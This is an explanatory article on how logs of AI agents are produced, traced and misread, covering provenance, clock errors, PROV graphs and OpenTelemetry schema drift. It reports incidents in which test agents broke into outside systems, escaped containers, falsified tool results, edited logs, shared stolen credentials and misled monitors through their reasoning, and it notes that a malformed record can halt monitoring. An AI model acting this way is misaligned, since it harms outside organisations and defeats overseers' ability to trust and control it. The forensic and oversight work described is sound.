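# Provenance and schema drift in the logs used for AI oversight and incident analysis

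## What logs record about an AI system and how they go wrong

A log is a series of records, each describing an event in a computer system, such as a user signing in or a file changing. System administrators have long used logs to find faults and trace break-ins. People who oversee AI now depend on them too, because an AI system can take thousands of actions with nobody watching, and the logs may be the only account of what it did. Logs can be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a clock running fast or a software update changing what a field means. Most of what investigators know about such errors comes from digital forensics, which recovers evidence from computers, and from the study of distributed systems, in which programs on many machines work together.

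### The records one run leaves

AI agents are the hardest cases. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that plans and acts towards goals in complex environments with little human input. In practice, an agent is usually a language model inside a scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a request to do something outside the model, such as running a command or searching the web. The scaffold returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step, and this repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. A run may take a few steps or several thousand.

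Different programs, in different organisations, record different parts of this.

| Record | Who or what writes it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The scaffold, or the testing software around it | The inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results of one run and, where the developer keeps it, the model's reasoning |
| Tool-call log | The scaffold | A short record for each call: tool, time, duration, success or failure |
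| Network log | Firewalls, proxies and similar equipment | Connections, with addresses, times and volumes, but seldom their content |
| Cloud audit log | The cloud provider | Which account used which administrative function |
| Evaluation result | The grading program | A score, sometimes with the grader's reasons |
| Affected party's logs | An outside organisation whose systems the agent reached | Requests and commands as they arrived there |

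The transcript is the most complete record, but it can still omit what the model saw. The model's inputs come partly from the scaffold, partly from the model's provider and, in a test, partly from the benchmark (the set of tasks), and Kirgis and colleagues warn that they can be hard to piece together afterwards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that reconstructing an incident requires the complete inputs, and also recommends logs from other components, such as filters. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a company that deploys an agent may be unable to monitor the context its users supply. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that text an attacker has planted in an agent's context may exist only briefly and be gone when the run ends.

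An evaluation result records the least information. An agent that fixes a software bug passes whether it understood the bug or copied the fix from the project's version history. Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in one benchmark that led to a 16% underestimate of Sonnet 4.5's performance.

The agent's scaffold does not write network logs, cloud audit logs or the affected party's logs, so a fault in the scaffold leaves them intact. But these logs generally identify only an address or an account, so linking them to a particular model and run requires further records.

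An incident in July 2026 left records of several of these kinds. Agents undergoing cybersecurity tests at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI dates the start of the relevant activity to 8 July and the compromise to 11–13 July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had rebuilt a timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the tests. OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Separately, two staff members of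 METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents were on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by text search, and a dump of over 70,000 messages and files from the message board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

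### A sample record

The invented record below describes one tool call. Its layout follows OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, an open standard for log records, and most of the attribute names come from Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent's program writes the record to a file on its own machine, and a separate collector program reads it from there.

```
Timestamp           2026-11-12T09:14:07.250Z
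ObservedTimestamp   2026-11-12T09:14:09.900Z
TraceId             5b8e...c21f
SpanId              91d0...07aa
Resource            service.name    = office-agent
                    service.version = 3.2.0
EventName           tool_result
Attributes          event.sequence  = 38
                    tool_name       = Bash
                    tool_use_id     = call-0193
                    success         = true
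                    duration_ms     = 412
                    tool_input      = (absent)
```

Timestamp gives the event time, when something happened, by the clock on the agent's machine. ObservedTimestamp gives the ingestion time, when the logging system received the record, by the collector's clock. The 2.65 seconds between them could be delay, or disagreement between the two clocks, or some of each, and a single record is not enough to tell. (Programs that use OpenTelemetry's own library typically set both fields at the same instant, in which case the second field adds nothing.)

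A trace is the linked record of one task across several programs, and a span is one timed operation within it. A reader can use TraceId and SpanId to find the other records of the same task. Resource identifies the program and its version but not the computer, which Claude Code's records also omit unless an administrator adds a name. The event.sequence field is a counter that puts one process's events in order, and tool_use_id distinguishes this call from every other. Claude Code writes a tool_result when the tool finishes, so if this record follows that practice, the command began about 0.4 seconds before the Timestamp.

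Reading these logs requires a schema, which defines each record's fields and their types, units and meanings. Without one, a reader can't be sure whether "success" means that the command achieved its purpose or only that it ended without an error. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) describes a fuller design for this kind of record that includes the step of the agent's plan that the call belonged to and the permission it used. With these fields, an investigator could find which calls used a given permission after the plan had changed.

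### From the event to the timeline

The command in the sample could have copied a customer file to an outside server without any program recording it. Claude Code logs a tool result only for a tool that has run. A refused call produces a separate permission record, so an investigator who searches only tool results will miss the refusal. Records can also be missing because of crashes, software bugs or overloaded machines, according to *SoK*, a survey of how forensic examiners reconstruct events (Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves, 2025). The completeness of the available records is the share of relevant events they capture.

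Each record's timestamp comes from a clock, which may be wrong. Clock offset is the difference between the clock's reading and reference time, and clock drift is the rate at which that offset changes. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, and every timestamp includes the accumulated error. Time-zone errors are larger, usually whole hours, and occur mostly where a system stores local time instead of UTC, the international reference. To correct for clock errors afterwards, an investigator needs a time anchor, a record that links a local timestamp to a time known from an independent source. If the outside server's accurate clock shows that the file arrived at 09:13:52, the agent's machine was running about 15 seconds fast. The forensic paper *Was the clock correct?* examines how to use such anchors to check a system clock.

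The scaffold then writes the record in its schema and can lose content in the process. When an administrator turns on logging of tool arguments, Claude Code truncates individual values over 512 characters and keeps roughly 4,000 characters in total. A long command that sends the file away in its last line could therefore look harmless in the log. Another problem is schema drift, a change in a record's fields or their meaning that the programs or people reading it have not allowed for. Anthropic has discontinued a Claude Code record called safety_event, which held the outcomes of certain checks, and versions from 2.1.312 onwards never send it. A chart of safety events would drop to zero as users upgraded, even if the agents' behavior had not changed.

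A record can reach the collector late, reach it twice because the sender tried again, or never reach it. Some organisations have Claude Code run a script to get the login details for their collector. If that script fails, the collector receives nothing from the session until the script works again.

Filters deliberately remove more information. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make tool arguments and results optional and advise, with good reason, against capturing instructions, inputs or outputs by default, since these are often large and sensitive. But under the default settings, an investigator can see, for example, that a command ran for 412 milliseconds but not what the command was. Filtering can also remove the information that identifies which agent acted. If an operator sets a low enough limit on the number of attributes in a record, the logging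 library first discards the parent agent's identifier from Claude Code's permission records, and then the identifier of the agent itself.

Programs overwrite old stored logs to save space, and anyone with sufficient access may edit them. Deleting a virtual machine in the cloud can also delete its logs. Tamper-evident storage lets a reader detect later changes to records but does not necessarily prevent them.

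Investigators usually work from a copy of the log that somebody exported with a query, and the query may be wrong. For example, a November query for one calendar day in New York time misses the first five hours of that day in UTC. Exports therefore need documentation. A record's provenance documents what produced it, under which identity and version, and what has happened to it since. Chain of custody is the account of who collected, held, copied or changed the evidence, and when. A lapse in custody can cast doubt on the authenticity of otherwise sound records.

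A parsing program next splits the export into fields. If the program is older than the log format, it may skip a field or misread a time. It may also leave some of the data unprocessed. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a tool that can analyse only 5,000 files at once, which leaves a gap the user may not notice.

Finally, the record becomes an entry on a timeline. Breitinger and colleagues define an entry as a timestamp, the place it came from and the context that gives it meaning, and they stress that an entry is not an event. The sample record yields an entry for a completed command. "The agent copied the customer file" is an inference from that entry, and other events could have produced the same one. The timestamp may also differ from the time of the event, because OpenTelemetry recommends that systems that support only one timestamp use the observed time when the source time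 is missing. The timeline then mixes ingestion times with event times, and sorting it can put an effect before its cause.

The happened-before relation is a safer guide to the order of events than timestamps. It places one event before another if the first could have influenced the second. The model's request for a tool call happened before the tool's result, even if the result has the earlier timestamp. Counters that number events also help, but they can restart. In Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, this happens when a session resumes, so a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one.

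Investigators can repair only some of these errors. If the stored original survives, they can redo a faulty export, parse or sort. They can't recover a command that the scaffold never recorded unless someone else's log contains it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing, redacted and detached logs as normal in real deployments, which seems right given how much the default settings leave out.

### Monitoring, reconstruction and audit

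How much an error in a log matters depends on what the log is used for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an auditable agent as one whose decisions and actions authorised parties can reconstruct and verify, during a run and after it. It links logging to monitoring and alerts while the agent works, and to reconstruction after an incident.

Live monitoring means checking records as they arrive, in time to stop harm in progress. The most damaging faults are delays and anything that silently disables an alarm. A record that arrives an hour late may be good evidence but no use to the person on duty. Schema drift is particularly dangerous because a rule that watches for safety_event raises no alarms after the upgrade, and the absence of alarms looks like good behaviour. A timestamp offset of a few seconds does little damage unless a rule compares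 times across machines. False alarms are often tolerable too. When the target is rare and drastic, such as a coding agent deleting a database, a person can easily check each suspected case, so Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the search to minimise misses.

Incident reconstruction tries to establish what happened, in what order and why, often days or weeks later. By then it hardly matters that a record arrived late, provided its event time survived, but clock errors, lost content and broken links between records matter a great deal. An agent may read a password within a second or two of opening a connection, so a small clock error can hide which came first, and the reason for its actions may exist only in a tool result that nobody kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore asks developers and deployers to be ready to share fuller logs than those in a first incident report. It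 concedes that a fuller investigation may be impossible where a customer's contract provides for zero data retention, under which the developer stores none of that customer's inputs or outputs.

An audit checks whether an organisation did what a law, a standard or its own policy required, perhaps over months in which nothing went visibly wrong. The organisation usually holds the records and has an interest in the result, so the worst errors are gaps, doubtful provenance and undetected changes. Suppose a developer hands over records of 500 runs, five of which broke a rule. The 1% rate means little unless the auditor knows how the developer chose those 500 from all its runs. A missing month of records could also change the finding, though a clock error of ten seconds rarely would. Schema drift is a problem too, because a long audit period is likely to span several software versions.

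The evidence in *Auditable Agents* suggests that the public default settings of agent software are not ready for audit. The obvious remedy is to turn on more logging, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that logging user data raises privacy concerns, and that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after an organisation replaces names with pseudonyms.

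## Establishing where each record came from

An investigator needs to know what produced a log, who could have changed it and who chose which records to hand over. Later work can't make up for a mistake about any of these. An accurate timestamp is of little use if the record belongs to a different agent, or if the export left out the runs that mattered.

### A procedure for tracing records

1. List every system that could hold relevant records, starting from what the agent could reach and not from the logs on offer. An agent that runs commands, installs software and browses the web may leave records in its scaffold, in its container (the isolated environment where its commands run), on the package server, in network equipment and on every site it visits. Each service that feeds a log needs its own line, since one can fall silent while the others keep reporting, as happened when OpenAI split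 up a service in November 2025 and lost some audit events until customers complained.
2. Note who could write to each system. That includes administrators, other programs and the agent under investigation.
3. Record how each export came about: the exact query, its date range and time zone, who ran it and when, how many results it returned, and any errors. "All relevant transcripts" is not enough, because nobody can rerun it.
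4. Fix a copy with a hash. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one character of the file gives a different string. The investigator computes the hash on receipt, stores it where the log's owner can't alter it, and works on a duplicate. The chain of custody then gets an entry for every transfer or conversion.

Operators should copy a system's records before repairing it. In early July 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents caused an outage in Artifactory, the server from which they installed software packages. OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh installation on 6 July, which erased the messages that agents had been leaving for one another there. The repair was reasonable, but METR's investigators later saw only one transcript from before the wipe and none of the messages from the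 ten days before it.

The second step gives very different answers for the main sources in that inquiry.

| Source | Who could write to it | How the investigators obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | OpenAI's logging mechanism, although agents falsified some of the tool results it recorded | OpenAI searched its transcripts and shared the matches |
| Log files inside the agents' containers | The agents, which often edited them | Not among their main sources |
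| Message board | Any agent able to install packages | OpenAI copied it on 20 July |
| Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face; agents also ran code on some of its servers | Through Hugging Face's published timeline |

The message board was a folder in Artifactory's cache, and agents posted by creating directories whose names were the messages. OpenAI's copy contained about 20 million files and directories, with timestamps running to 19 July. OpenAI said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster of machines running Artifactory by that date. They could therefore have altered the board before anyone copied it. METR found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but found none that had succeeded. It thought a material change was unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make one, but its investigators had no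 transcripts from the break-in that gave agents those rights. A hash wouldn't help much, since one computed on 20 July, for example, would show only that the file hasn't changed since then.

An investigator's own notes need the same care. METR's report quotes an agent that had set off a false alarm on the board, but the investigators say in a footnote that they lost track of which agent it was and that the quotation may come from another project. They had found many similar passages, so the uncertainty matters little, but recording a transcript identifier and position beside each quotation would have avoided it.

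### Writing the history down: PROV

Showing how one record led to another takes more than a list of sources. The usual vocabulary for it comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. It has three basic types. An entity, in the summary given by the metadata organisation Dublin Core, is a "physical, digital, or conceptual thing with fixed aspects", such as a file or a prompt. Because the aspects are fixed, editing a file produces a new entity. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears responsibility for an activity and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the employee who sets a task and the AI system that carries it out are both agents.

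Suppose that the command in the earlier sample record did copy a customer file to an outside server, and that an employee called Dana had set the task. In simplified form, the PROV description would be:

```
entity     customers.csv     the file on the agent's machine
entity     command-0193      the text of the command
entity     upload-0193       the copy on the outside server
activity   call-0193         the running of the command
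agent      office-agent      software, version 3.2.0
agent      Dana              person

call-0193      used                customers.csv
call-0193      used                command-0193
upload-0193    wasGeneratedBy      call-0193
upload-0193    wasDerivedFrom      customers.csv
call-0193      wasAssociatedWith   office-agent
office-agent   actedOnBehalfOf     Dana
```

The relations point from a result back to its source, so an investigator who starts with the file on the outside server can follow them to the call, the command, the software and Dana. If office-agent had handed the job to a sub-agent, the record would have one more actedOnBehalfOf line. Following those lines to the end reconstructs the whole chain of delegation, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*.

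Each line in the graph also needs evidence, and the sample record supports only some of them. Its tool_input field was absent, so the text of command-0193 would have to come from another source, and the record doesn't mention Dana. An investigator who draws the graph without noting which record supports each line will soon be unable to tell findings from guesses. The same vocabulary covers custody. The export is an entity derived from the collector's stored log through a query that a particular employee ran.

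PROV predates AI agents of this kind and has no specific terms for prompts or models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It defines an AI agent as a subtype of PROV's agent, and tool executions and model invocations as activities. A model invocation uses a prompt and a particular model, described by its name, provider and settings, and generates a response. A tool execution can be "informed by" a model invocation. In the example, this would put the model's decision between Dana's request and the command. If text on a web page had given the model the idea of uploading the file, that text would be in the prompt linked to the invocation, provided that the system had kept the prompt.

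Souza and colleagues designed the extension around a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics simulation scores the options for the next one and a language model picks among them, taking its earlier decisions into account. One bad choice can therefore spoil many later layers. With the graph, a user can trace a surprising decision at layer 2 back to the exact prompt and response, then find everything that depended on that decision.

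Souza and colleagues' evaluation was preliminary. They ran their example queries on a workflow that imitated the real one, because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and they did not measure how often the graph was complete or correct. Programmers have to mark each tool in the code and send model calls through a special wrapper, so a tool that somebody forgot to mark would presumably be missing from the graph. The implementation also records only an agent's identifier and name, although the design has room for the versions of the model and tools. Surapani and colleagues note that a task with dozens of calls, several sub-agents and thousands of retrieved documents produces a graph that takes a lot of computation to search.

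### Working out who acted

The lines that link an action to an agent are the easiest to get wrong, because they usually identify only a credential, and the reader has to infer who was using it. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry valid credentials but can't be traced to a task a human authorised. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments, though an industry survey is weak evidence for the exact figure.

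Shared credentials are the simplest case. An API key works for whoever holds it, so the receiving service can't tell the intended agent from another agent or a thief. On 10 July an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board, where hundreds of other agents could read them. Another agent chose a particular stolen token because its account looked more established. The agents also sent some traffic through a machine they had taken over from a customer of the cloud company Modal. Someone working only from Hugging Face's logs could have traced the activity to an innocent user's account and an unrelated business's address.

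An agent may also act legitimately under a user's account. For example, Dana might use OAuth, a standard way to let one program act for a person on another service, to grant office-agent a permission such as email.send. That permission does not include the task, the recipients or the chain of delegation. If the mail server logs only Dana's account, messages the agent wrote look the same as messages Dana typed. Giving the agent and the user separate identities would fix this, provided the server records both.

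Sub-agents make a record's origin harder to establish. An orchestrating agent may give a sub-agent only part of the task, and the sub-agent may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the program both agents run in. If the log attributes every action to the parent, three sub-agents working in parallel look like one agent acting inconsistently. An investigator may be able to separate them by span and tool-call identifiers, but not to recover an instruction that the parent passed on without logging it.

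The model's name can also be misleading. Providers often offer a general name and later point it at a newer version, without the customer changing anything. The sample code in PROV-AGENT requests "gpt-4o", a name that OpenAI moved from one dated version to another during 2024. Two records with identical model fields can therefore come from different models, and a change in behaviour caused by the switch may look like the result of a new prompt. OpenTelemetry's conventions have separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, and an investigator needs the second.

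*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a record with separate fields for the agent's version, the model and the prompt's version. This record would show a change of prompt, but the paper's example for the model field is a plain product name, which could stay the same when the provider changes the underlying model. Records of unreleased models need even more detail. One of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and the public name alone would identify the wrong model.

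On the July message board, agents chose their own names and anyone could post under any of them. METR's investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a phase of some joint project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Several agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day at least 19 had posted public keys, and they had signed 429 messages between them. Valid signatures from the same key showed that one key-holder had written the messages, but nothing tied the key to a particular run, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. The investigators were not confident that a name usually meant one agent until they had enough transcripts to trace messages to the runs that produced them.

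### The agent's account and the infrastructure's records

A transcript mixes two kinds of evidence that can disagree. The scaffold records the tool calls, while the model writes the reasoning and the summaries of what it has done. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, describe an agent for diagnosing cloud faults that reported searching the Montreal region when it had actually sent a request for Ashburn.

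Vispute and Kadam's remedy is to record tool calls a second time, in logs the agent can't write to. One program sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response. Another logs each shell command before it runs, and a third watches for files that appear, change or vanish. After the session, a script compares these logs with the agent's own record, looking for calls the agent left out or made up, and calls whose tool name or inputs don't match. It then produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam have only preliminary experience with the design, and say they are still testing it across varied workloads.

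The comparison covers what the agent did but not why. If one run checks a database component because it is working through a list, and another checks it because of a clue in an error message, the intercepted calls will be identical. The design also relies on the agent staying inside its container. Agents in the July incident broke out of theirs and falsified tool results from outside, so at least one of the independent records should come from a different machine.

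Anthropic learned how misleading an agent's explanation can be. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Based on Claude's reasoning, the report stated that Claude believed the systems it attacked were part of the exercise.

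In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic gave fresh copies of the model each tool result from the run without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to take the results as signs of a real system. Anthropic also reran the model from points within the transcript, which it edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

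These experiments don't establish what the model believed, and Anthropic describes its evidence from the model's internal activity as weak. The company first reported as a finding that the agent thought it was in a simulation, but the experiments show that this was an inference from the agent's own account. Automated reviewers can also mistake an agent's account for fact. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read the model's reasoning, they missed the PyPI case because they accepted its reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

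An outsider's records can also contain an agent's own account of its actions. In July, one agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under the description "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The repository is good evidence that somebody submitted the code, and when, but the description is only the agent's claim about what the code was for.

### How selection shaped the July inquiry

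OpenAI at first gave METR's investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked, for a total of roughly 285. The investigators learned only on their second visit that OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain, the vulnerabilities involved, the Modal machine and the message board's address.

A search like that suits a security team tracing a break-in, but the investigators wanted to know how the agents reasoned and worked together, and much of that happened before the attack began. To find out what they were missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the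 exercise with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to transcripts in the set. OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30%, allowing for matches the search had missed.

The first set therefore held a minority of the activity, even on the subject it was meant to cover. Comparing the transcripts with the board worked well because the board was a separate record. Checking the 285 transcripts against one another would not have revealed that most of the transcripts were missing from the set.

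On 3 August the investigators had proposed a broader dataset. OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial additional time, and the investigators agreed to continue without it and describe the limitation. After its own replication, OpenAI invited them back and supplied the results of a much simpler search for every transcript from 7–13 July that contained the board's address. The search covered runs of ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark on which the agents were being tested. It found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that the agents in the final dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

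With 285 transcripts, the investigators were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. The larger set let them see who wrote and read most messages, follow the joint projects from start to finish, and discover that agents had falsified some tool results, which an earlier scan for deception had missed.

OpenAI's first search included the board's address among its terms, so it seemingly should have found most of the same agents. METR's report does not explain why it didn't. Perhaps OpenAI required several terms to appear together, or searched a smaller pool. Readers would not have to guess if they had the exact query.

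The simple search could also miss relevant transcripts. The two sets together came to about 1,300 transcripts, so around 100 of the original 285 were not among the 1,196. If an agent took part in the attack but its transcript did not contain the board's address, it would be in the data only if the keyword search had caught it. The investigators could not rule out that other models had played a small part, and a search limited to two models would not find them.

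### Searching for incidents nobody had reported

The July inquiry began with a known attack. Unknown attacks are harder to find because investigators have no victim's timeline to work from and must guess which records might matter. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that, before its incidents came to light, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

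Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To move quickly, Anthropic used an agentic search, in which an AI system decides where to look, and this missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, though the July report had dated the earliest incidents to April. A more careful reading of the 141,006 runs would not have found the fourth incident, because the search had left its transcripts out of the set to be scanned.

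Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of sub-agents. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

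This is much better evidence than the July review. Recovering the known incidents is a useful test, though there were only four and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The first pass could miss a run that reached the internet without leaving an address in its transcript. The second pass relied on Claude to judge other Claude models, and the PyPI case had already shown that a model's reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer.

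OpenAI has published less about its own search. In late July it said it was reviewing "broader activity from our models" as well as the Hugging Face attack. According to a Reuters report carried by CTech, the company was looking into further containment failures, and one source described them as limited and said none of the agents were thought to have left OpenAI's network.

Other people revealed more serious cases. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 7 September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story. Two days later, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that independent researchers had found unauthorised posts and data-sharing by agents that OpenAI had seemingly built. Without OpenAI's transcripts, it is hard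 to confirm that OpenAI built them.

Outsiders have had trouble getting the logs. US Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, asking about the incidents and requesting the logs. OpenAI's reply of 31 August referred to its Black Hat presentation. In a second letter, dated 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said that OpenAI had failed to release the logs.

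## Reading records whose format has changed

An investigator who knows where a log came from still has to work out what its fields mean, which depends on the version of the software that wrote it. Agent software changes quickly, so a log covering a few months may contain several formats. Schema drift is more likely to make a program produce a wrong number without raising an error than to make the log unreadable.

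### Six kinds of schema drift

The invented records below, with shortened field names, show how each kind misleads a program written for the old format.

| Kind of drift | Before | After | What the old program reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed field | system = openai | provider.name = openai | A call with no provider |
| Changed type or unit | duration = 412 (milliseconds) | duration = 0.412 (seconds) | A call that took under a millisecond |
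| Changed meaning under the same name | input_tokens = 200 (new text only) | input_tokens = 10200 (all text) | About 50 times as much use |
| New category value | operation = invoke_agent | operation = invoke_workflow | One agent run fewer |
| One record split into several | One agent record listing three tool calls | One agent record and three tool records | Four operations instead of one |
| Default that hides a missing value | output_tokens absent | output_tokens = 0 | A model that wrote nothing |

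A renamed field is the easiest to repair, because the value is unchanged and a translation table can restore the old name. Merged fields are harder to repair, as in version 1.26.0 of OpenTelemetry's conventions, which, according to the project's *Releases*, replaced four fields for SQL tables, Cassandra tables, MongoDB collections and Cosmos DB containers with a single db.collection.name. Anyone can convert the old records to the new form, but converting back requires knowing which database product each record came from.

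A change in a field's data type can be hard to see because the value looks the same on screen. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes a library called Spring AI that uses the right field names but writes every value as text. If an alert for calls above 200 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) compared these values as text, it would miss a call of 1,000 tokens, because "1000" sorts before "200" when 1 comes before 2.

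A change in a field's meaning is the hardest to detect, because the field is still present with the same name and type. OpenTelemetry specifies that the count of input tokens should include any that the provider served from a cache. Anthropic's interface reports cached tokens separately, so a library that copies Anthropic's input count leaves them out. If the library's developers later correct this, the count recorded for an identical call could jump from 200 to 10,200.

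New category values cause errors in programs that work from a fixed list. Groves found that the OpenLIT library recorded the provider as "gemini", where the conventions specify "gcp.gemini". If the library were corrected, a filter written for the old value would miss the new records, and Gemini use would appear to stop. The conventions also require a separate span for each tool call, but OpenLIT attached tool calls to the agent's own span. If its developers fix that too, a chart that counts spans will show a sudden rise in agent activity, even if the agents are making no more tool calls than before.

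Default values for missing fields distort totals and averages. A reader can exclude an absent token count, or at least report how many are absent, but a default of zero looks like a measurement. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, an explainer from a database company, describes the rule in OpenTelemetry's conventions that a program should leave out a token count it can't obtain efficiently and not guess.

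### Why a parser should fail loudly

Whether drift does lasting harm depends a good deal on what the parser does when a field isn't where it expects. In the programming language Python, the difference can be a few characters:

```
provider = record["gen_ai.system"]        # stops with an error if the field is missing
provider = record.get("gen_ai.system")    # carries on with an empty value
```

With the first line, the program stops when an upgrade changes the format. Somebody has to find out why, and reports come out late, but the team knows which day the format changed and can still process the unread records. With the second line, the program keeps running and produces results that look normal. The team may discover the error months later, after people have acted on the results and perhaps after the original records have expired. Groves describes such unnoticed errors as the usual outcome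 with OpenTelemetry data, where a mismatched field name puts a zero on the dashboard and raises no error.

People are bad at noticing missing data, even when they are looking for problems, because a chart drawn from incomplete data can still look normal. While preparing their report on the July attack, METR's investigators had an AI agent draw a figure. The agent left out a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

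In live monitoring, failing loudly can be a mistake, because a parser that halts at the first strange record stops the monitoring until somebody restarts it. An agent that can write to the log could cause this deliberately by planting a malformed record. A better design is to move unreadable records to a separate store, continue with the rest, and raise an alarm as soon as that store contains anything. The parser also needs to know which fields may legitimately be missing. OpenTelemetry's conventions always require the provider's name but require the requested model only "if available", so a missing provider is good evidence of drift, but a missing model is not.

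### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are a useful example because they have changed repeatedly and many agent programs more or less follow them. The conventions assign names and meanings to fields so that different libraries write comparable records. The project formed a group to develop them in April 2024, after several companies had already invented their own names. Greptime lists the main changes since version 1.37, released in mid-2025.

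| Version | Change | What could break |
|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | gen_ai.provider.name replaces gen_ai.system; three fields replace separate events for each message | Filters on the provider; searches of message events |
| 1.38 | New guidance on the "kind" label of agent spans | Filters on that label |
| 1.40 | New fields for cached tokens; guide to counting Anthropic's input tokens | Comparisons of token totals over time |
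| 1.41 | Tool spans must include the tool's name; new invoke_workflow operation; separate definitions for remote and local agents | Exact matches on span names; counts of agent runs |

The best-known change in version 1.37 is the renaming of gen_ai.system, but the change in how messages are recorded affects investigators more. Libraries had written one event for each message, so long conversations produced many small records that were hard to query. Under 1.37 they put the whole exchange into three fields, for the system instructions, the inputs and the outputs. A search for the old message events returns nothing from an upgraded program, even though it may be recording as much text as before.

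The changes to agent spans are subtler. Each span has a kind. CLIENT usually means that the program called something outside itself, and INTERNAL means that the work happened within the program. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* previously had one definition for agent runs, which recommended CLIENT but allowed INTERNAL for agents in the same process. Version 1.41 split it into two definitions, one for each kind. If a library used to label every agent run CLIENT and now labels local ones INTERNAL, a monitor that finds agent runs by looking for CLIENT will miss the local ones. A query for spans called exactly "execute_tool" will also miss one called "execute_tool web_search".

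OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* makes the new format opt-in to avoid breaking everyone's dashboards at once. Libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions should keep writing the old format by default. An operator who wants the new one sets the environment variable OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN to gen_ai_latest_experimental. The library then writes the latest version it supports and stops writing the old one.

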